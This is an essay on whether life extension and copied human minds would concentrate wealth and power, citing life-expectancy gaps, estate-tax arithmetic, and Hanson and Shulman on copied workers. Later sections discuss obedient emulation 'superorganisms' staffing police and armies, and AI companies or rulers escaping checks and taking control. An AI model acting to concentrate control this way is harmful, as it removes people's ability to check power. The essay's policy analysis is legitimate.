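Rich people already live much longer than poor people. Congdon (2026), in *The Ethics of Extending Life*, cites a finding that American men in the top 1 percent of earners live 14.6 years longer than men in the bottom 1 percent, and that the gap for women is 10 years. Spoer, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Within-City Average Life Expectancy "Gaps"*, found an average gap of 11.8 years between the longest-lived and shortest-lived neighbourhoods of the same city, across 948 American cities. *The life expectancy gap* reports that in Germany in 2020–2022, men in the most deprived areas lived 7.2 years less than men in the least deprived, and women 4.3 years less.

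*The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades* (Hagen, Laun and colleagues, 2025) followed 9.4 million people aged 40 and over. The gap in life expectancy between men at the top and bottom of the income scale grew from 3.5 years in the 1960s to 10.9 years in the 2010s. It grew steadily, even though incomes became more equal until about 1990. In 1968 the poorest men were slightly less likely to smoke than the richest, but by 2017 their odds of smoking were more than four times as high. Deaths that healthier living can prevent account for much of the widening, while gains from treating disease went almost equally to rich and poor.

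Research in Denmark suggests the same. Sciencenews.dk's *Surprising reasons for inequality in life expectancy* reports that new treatments for blood clots saved rich and poor patients equally well in the first year. The poorer survivors then died sooner of other causes, such as lung cancer or diabetes, so they gained fewer years from the treatment.

Other evidence suggests that medical advances favour the educated. *Health Inequality, Education and Medical Innovation* (Glied and Lleras-Muney, 2003) found that the survival advantage of educated Americans was larger for diseases in which medicine had advanced more. *Innovative technologies and social inequalities in health*, a review of earlier studies, reports that richer people had higher cholesterol than poorer people before cholesterol-lowering statins arrived, and lower cholesterol afterwards. It also notes that such gaps can shrink again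 as poorer people take up a treatment.

Who pays for a treatment may explain part of the disagreement. Danish hospitals treat blood clots free of charge, but Danes who take semaglutide only to lose weight pay for it themselves. Hasselbalch, Andrea and colleagues (2025), in *Association between socioeconomic factors and semaglutide use for weight loss*, found that 3.6 percent of the richest quarter of Danish adults without diabetes used it in 2023, compared with 1.3 percent of the poorest quarter. Yet in a separate sample, obesity was twice as common among the poorest. At about €80 a week, a year's supply would cost anyone in the poorest quarter at least 16 percent of their income. The state helps to pay for this kind of drug for Danes with diabetes, and an earlier study found a much narrower gap among them, with 11.4 percent of the highest earners using it compared with 9.5 percent of the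 lowest.

A treatment for ageing that patients had to buy would probably spread as semaglutide did among Danes without diabetes. Public funding would narrow the gap between rich and poor without closing it, because poorer people would still smoke more and do more dangerous work. If the treatment delayed cancer, diabetes and heart disease together, it might help poor patients more than a new heart drug would, because fewer of them would survive one disease only to die soon after of another.

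Much also depends on how simple the treatment is. Clinics now sell rich customers packages of genetic tests, scans and advice. Jordan Weiss, who studies ageing at New York University, told Congdon that these customers are mainly paying for someone to interpret the results. Most people's doctors do not have time for that. A single pill would need much less interpretation.

### Whether longer lives would make fortunes larger

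A longer life concentrates wealth only by postponing the taxes and division among heirs that may follow the owner's death. A fortune of $100 million that earns 4 percent a year after inflation grows to about $320 million in 30 years and $1.05 billion in 60, before tax and spending, whether or not its original owner is still alive.

Suppose the same $100 million passed to a new generation every 30 years. Each time, the state took 40 percent, the top rate of American estate tax, and two children shared the rest. After 60 years, each of the four grandchildren would have about $95 million. The long-lived owner would have about eleven times as much as any of them.

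That comparison exaggerates the effect of a longer life. Rich families avoid much of the estate tax, and in many American states a trust can hold a fortune for centuries. A family that already uses such a trust would gain little from a founder who lived to 150. Long-lived owners would also have more years to spend, lose or give away their money.

Legislators can also tax wealth at fixed intervals instead of at death. Britain charges many trusts up to 6 percent of their value every ten years, and Canada generally taxes a trust every 21 years as if it had sold its assets. Six charges at 6 percent over 60 years would take about 31 percent of a fortune, compared with 64 percent for two estate taxes at 40 percent, but a higher periodic rate would close the gap.

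A fortune's share of the economy is a better guide to its owner's power than the fortune's absolute size. If the economy grew by 2 percent a year, the fortune that grew 10.5 times would roughly triple its share. It is less clear whether all the rich could do this at once. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell explains that if machines are nearly useless without workers, each extra machine lowers the return on the others and raises wages. Faster saving by the rich would then reduce the share of income that goes to owners. If machines could keep adding value without workers, faster saving could widen the gap between the rich and everyone else.

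Trammell also points out that two firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots without making incomes noticeably less equal, because people spend so little on carrots. People could spend far more on a treatment for ageing. The imaginary South African company that sold only to the richest tenth of households took in about 3.5 percent of all household income. The seller's profits might therefore concentrate wealth faster than its customers' longer lives would.

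### Rulers, judges and founders who stay

In some institutions, only death or ill health limits a person's time in power. US Supreme Court justices, for example, serve for life. The law professors Steven Calabresi and James Lindgren calculated in 2006 that justices who left the court before 1970 had served about 15 years on average, and those who left afterwards about 26. One reason for the increase was that justices lived longer. A treatment that added 30 healthy years could more than double the later average.

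Company founders can keep control in a similar way. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly a seventh of Meta but controls more than half of the votes, because his shares carry extra voting rights. Many investors want such rights to expire a fixed number of years after a company joins the stock market. Under this rule, founders would lose their extra votes even if they had not retired or died.

Dictators are the usual example, and the World Economic Forum includes them in Davis's list of possible harms. Death is not the main way they lose power. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that members of their own regimes overthrew about two-thirds of the 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that when a dictator dies in office, the regime survives in about nine cases out of ten.

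Even so, a ruler's death can greatly change a regime that survives it. China began its economic reforms two years after Mao Zedong died, and the Soviet Union released more than a million prisoners within months of Stalin's death. If rulers had a treatment for ageing, people in such countries might wait decades longer for changes like these. Rivals who could no longer expect to outlive the ruler might also be quicker to attempt a coup.

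Elected leaders are less of a concern, since voters and term limits remove most of them long before they die. Fixed terms would work just as well for judges, and a legislature can introduce them before any treatment exists. Countries where nobody can limit the ruler's time in office don't have this remedy.

### Whether a supplier could withhold treatment

The British security entrepreneur Phil Cleary, in *Billionaires are seizing control of human lifespan*, argues that the owner of a life-extending drug could refuse to supply it to a politician, a business rival or their children. He thinks the threat alone would make powerful people submit. Cleary has written a thriller with a similar plot, and he offers no real case of a company doing this to an individual.

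A company would gain little power over its users by threatening to withhold an ordinary life-extension pill. Companies sell pills to wholesalers, so a politician whose supply stopped could ask a friend to buy some. If one dose were enough, the company would have nothing left to withhold after treatment. A patient who needed a dose every year would usually start ageing again at the normal rate if the supply stopped, so the harm would come slowly. A government could also issue a compulsory licence or seize the factory.

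A company's threat to cut off treatment would be more serious if it made each batch for a named patient, or if a server had to approve every dose. Stopping treatment might also be dangerous in itself, for example if patients needed the drug to keep reprogrammed cells under control. A regulator could look for these features before approving a treatment and insist on a second supplier.

Companies have withheld medicines from a whole country, as Abbott did in Thailand, and governments can cut off foreign users of products made on their territory, as the American order to Anthropic showed. A country that depends on foreign suppliers therefore has more reason to fear losing access over a trade dispute than over a personal grudge.

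A copied mind would be much easier to threaten than a patient who depends on a medicine. Its host could stop it at once, slow it down or change it, and no pharmacy could supply a substitute. Relatives who loved the copy would be open to the same pressure. The claim that unequal access would concentrate power is therefore much stronger for copied minds than for medicines.

### Who would own copied workers

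A host that can copy a mind can also put the copies to work. In *If Uploads Come First*, the American economist Robin Hanson (1994) considers what might happen if people learned to copy brains before they learned to build AI of human ability. He begins with a contract lawyer whose mind already runs on a computer. Someone offers to lend her the money for a second computer to run a copy of her. The copy would start life in debt but fully trained. She might agree if the copy could earn enough to repay the loan and still find life worth living.

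The same offer would be worth making for a third copy, and a fourth, until lawyers' wages had fallen to the least that she, or some other copied lawyer, would accept. Most lawyers might then be copies of one person, and many of the original lawyers would be out of work. A few willing people would be enough to cause this, since copies of each could fill thousands of jobs. Hanson expects the process to favour minds that still value life when it is hard and short, because they would agree to the most copies.

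Total wealth would rise, however, because much more work would get done. Hanson argues that ordinary people could gain if they owned a share of the companies that lent money to the copies, because their investments would more than make up for their lower wages. In his later book, *The Age of Em*, employers train one emulation for a job and copy it a million times, and the economy may double in size every few weeks. The book's summary describes emulations that work most of the time for wages near subsistence, while human beings live comfortably on the margins.

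The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Hanson makes this sound grimmer than it is. On Econlib (2016), Caplan compares people to shareholders and emulations to rank-and-file workers, who do not dominate the shareholders they work for.

Caplan's comparison is reassuring only for people who own shares. The poorest half of American households own about 1 percent of the country's shares, and in poorer countries most people own none. Hanson's result depends on people holding a mixture of investments before wages fall, and he admits that many would not prepare. He suggests that governments tax the copies and compensate the people who lose out. That would work only in countries where the copies or their owners paid tax.

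Hanson also assumes that the copied lawyer makes her own decisions and keeps her wages. But the law gives a copy no rights, so the wages would go to whoever controlled the copy. If a lawyer's work sells for $150,000 a year and a copy costs $20,000 a year to run, the owner of 1,000 copies would make $130 million a year. If other companies could also copy lawyers, competition would push the price of the work towards $20,000, and clients would receive most of the benefit. An owner could keep the large profit only by stopping others from copying equally good lawyers.

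Patents and licences would therefore matter as much here as they do for drugs. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, notes that a company that paid to train and improve emulations would need some way to prevent unlicensed copying. Patents and copyright might help, but the incentive for piracy would be greater than for any program sold today. Hanson warns that someone who stole a copy could make millions more and force them to work.

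None of this could begin at today's computing prices, which would probably have to fall for decades before running a copied mind cost less than a lawyer's salary.

Hanson warns governments that delaying mind-copying technology could make its effects less equal, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. The first few dozen people copied could then fill almost every job before anyone else had a chance. He also thinks treating the copies as property would be unwise, since separate and exploited classes are the ones that rebel.

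### Copies that never disobey

Carl Shulman's main concern in the same paper is that emulations could be kept obedient. A company or state could test an emulation in staged situations and save it when it was most alert and loyal. It could then make as many copies as it needed, let each work for a short time, delete each one before it had time to change its mind, and start a fresh copy. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related copies willing to die for shared aims.

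People might volunteer for this. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone who believes this may regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening.

Such copies could staff an entire army, police force and civil service. Shulman imagines a state with one loyal copy for every other resident, and writes that it could use them to protect a liberal constitution or to impose a permanent tyranny. He also sees a benefit for weapons inspections, because two countries that distrusted each other could form joint teams of copies to inspect both sides' weapons, and delete the copies before they could pass on anything else they had learned.

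Countries that banned copied workers might not be able to keep their bans. If one state allowed such workers and its economy grew much faster, others would have to follow or fall behind. Shulman doubts that anything short of a world authority could prevent this.

Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that companies and emulations could get most of the same benefits from property rights, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree before being copied that each copy would end when its money ran out. Hanson also notes that shared values are common in small teams and rare in whole nations, probably because they are hard to maintain on a large scale. Copies started from one saved state would learn less from their different jobs. He sees no reason to expect one group to take over the world.

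Hanson's reply is convincing for ordinary business, where a company that could not learn would lose customers. It is weaker for police and soldiers, because a ruler might accept less inventive guards in return for complete loyalty. According to Svolik's figures, most of the dictators who were forced out fell to people inside their own regimes. A ruler with copied guards and a treatment for ageing might therefore face little risk of being overthrown or dying of old age.

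This is still speculation about a technology that may be decades away, but its most useful lesson is that it matters who commands copied minds. A legislature could require several independent bodies to approve any use of them, or of similar software, in the army or police.

### The same argument about AI companies

Hanson's story begins with copied brains because he thought human-level AI might be harder to build. But AI models already do a good deal of skilled work, and the earliest estimate for a convincing human emulation is the late 2040s, so workers that can be duplicated will probably come from AI companies first. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes an argument like Hanson's about AGI, meaning AI that could do nearly any human job. If AI workers multiplied faster than the factories and equipment they needed, each extra worker would add less, and wages might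 fall below what a human needs to live. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that governments and companies that no longer depended on people's work would have less reason to care about them, and that those already in power would become harder to remove.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests three things that might stop an AI company from taking control: several rivals might hold one another back, many smaller groups might run open-source models, or a government might require the AI to obey it rather than its maker. Rivals and open models would spread the power. A government that commanded the AI would hold the power, so this protects citizens only if they can control the government. A company that copied minds would face the same checks, but might have no rivals in its first years. Copied workers would also compete with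 cheap AI that needed no brain scan, which could leave their owner with little profit.

### Exclusion, domination and mutual respect

Unequal access could also harm people without anyone intending it. In their IILJ paper, Buchanan, Cole and Keohane argue that an invention that spreads slowly can cause two injustices besides deprivation, one of which is exclusion. They imagine drugs that improve thinking and communication so much that most people begin to work together in a new, more productive way. Those without the drugs could take part badly or not at all, and would in effect be newly disabled. American law requires public buildings to have ramps because keeping wheelchair users out is unjust, even if they are otherwise comfortable. By the same reasoning, people shut out of the main forms of work would have a claim to the drugs.

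The other injustice is domination. Before American women won the vote in 1920, men's control of politics was an injustice to them, whether or not they were poor. If a new technology gave its users similar control, everyone else would have a grievance even if they had enough to eat.

Exclusion is easy to imagine if only some people can get a treatment for ageing. Surgeons take a long time to train, so hospitals might prefer treated applicants who will work for another 60 years over untreated ones who will retire in 25. Banks might offer treated people longer loans. If average lifespans rose, a government might raise the pension age for everybody, and untreated people might then die before they could collect. Domination would also require some way to turn extra years into control over others, such as a fortune or an office that the holder never has to give up.

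The philosopher Michael Blake (2025), in *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, describes a subtler danger, that unequal lifespans could weaken citizens' concern for one another. A democracy needs citizens who will sometimes accept less than they could get because they take one another's interests seriously. Blake thinks people learn this partly by recognising that their lives have a similar shape. Rich and poor both turn 30 and 50, choose work, fall in love and expect to die at about the same age. If the rich lived to 160 and the poor to 80, turning 50 would mean something quite different to each. Blake cites research suggesting that rich people already tend to explain poverty by some natural difference between themselves and the poor, and he fears a real biological difference would strengthen this habit.

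Nobody has measured this effect of unequal lifespans, and Blake presents it as a risk. Existing evidence does not settle whether it would occur. Rich Americans already live 10 to 15 years longer than poor ones, but few people notice the difference among those they meet, so it may have little influence on how they think of one another. They would certainly notice a gap of 80 years. Blake says his argument is not a decisive reason to condemn life extension.

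### The case against holding treatments back

Davis has argued since *Collective suttee* (2004) that governments should not try to prevent these outcomes by banning the treatment until everyone can have it. The paper compares such a ban to the custom of burning widows on their husbands' funeral pyres. Many patients who need a new kidney never get one, but nobody proposes to end kidney transplants. A ban would take decades of life from some people without giving any to the rest, which philosophers call levelling down. Davis accepts that unequal access does some harm to those who miss out. By his measure, someone with a 20 percent chance of getting a treatment that adds 100 years of life loses 20 more years by dying than if the treatment did not exist. He considers this harm too small to justify a ban.

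The argument is strong as long as the treated do not gain power over the untreated. If they did, limiting the treatment would protect the untreated from being controlled by others, so it would not be levelling down. The disagreement therefore depends on the four claims. Even if the treated would gain power, a narrower rule is usually available. Term limits, for example, deal with judges who stay too long, and do not shorten anyone's life.

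A ban would probably fail. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane point out that when one country prohibits a line of research, scientists tend to continue it in another. Only the rich could then travel abroad for treatment.

Davis would have the state subsidise treatment as far as it can afford to, partly through a modest tax on those who buy it. Nicholas Agar, reviewing Davis's *New Methuselahs*, doubts that taxing "rejuvenated billionaires" would raise enough if the treatment were very expensive. How many patients the tax could cover depends on the cost of production. Suppose a treatment sells for $1 million, plus a 10 percent tax. If it also costs $1 million to make, ten buyers pay for one extra patient. If it costs $1,000 to make and the state can buy at that price, each buyer pays for 100 extra patients. Agar also thinks billionaires could do more good by spending their money on the urgent needs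 of the poor, though he would not forbid them to invest in longevity.

Davis expects prices to fall, as they did for television sets. Prices of HIV drugs and sofosbuvir fell only once rival manufacturers entered the market, and gene therapies still lack such rivals. Competition between the reprogramming companies would help lower prices.

A patent is also short compared with a greatly extended life. If a treatment reached the market with ten years left on its patent, somebody aged 40 could start taking a cheap copy at 50 and still gain most of the benefit. At a 4 percent annual return, a richer neighbour's ten-year head start would add about 48 percent to their wealth, which is far from permanent rule. But many people who were 75 at the launch would die before the copies arrived. The argument also fails for a treatment that nobody else can make once the patent ends, and for a hosted copied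 mind, which its owner could control without a patent.

### Signs that the risk is growing

Governments can watch for several developments, some of which would appear years before the worst outcomes.

| Sign | Why it matters | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The income gap widens for deaths that medical treatment can prevent | Access to treatment, and not only smoking or dangerous work, would be dividing rich from poor | Death records linked to income |
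| One company buys its rivals or owns a patent they all need | Patients would have no other supplier | Merger filings and patent licences |
| Patients need repeated doses that the maker releases to each person by name | The maker could cut off an individual | The conditions of approval |
| Lenders, employers or pension rules begin to assume that people have had the treatment | Untreated people would lose work, loans or pensions | Contracts, job advertisements and pension laws |
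| Leaders abolish term limits, or founders extend their special voting rights | People could turn a longer life into longer control | Constitutions and company rules |
| Running a copied mind costs less than a skilled worker's salary | Owners would have a reason to make many copies | Computing prices |
| One office gains sole command of software that does the work of police or soldiers | A ruler would need the cooperation of fewer people | Government contracts and budgets |

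The first sign is the easiest to measure, but only in countries that keep suitable records. Sweden and Denmark can already link deaths and prescriptions to income. A health ministry elsewhere would have to start keeping such records several years before a treatment goes on sale, because without earlier figures it could not tell whether the treatment had widened the gap.
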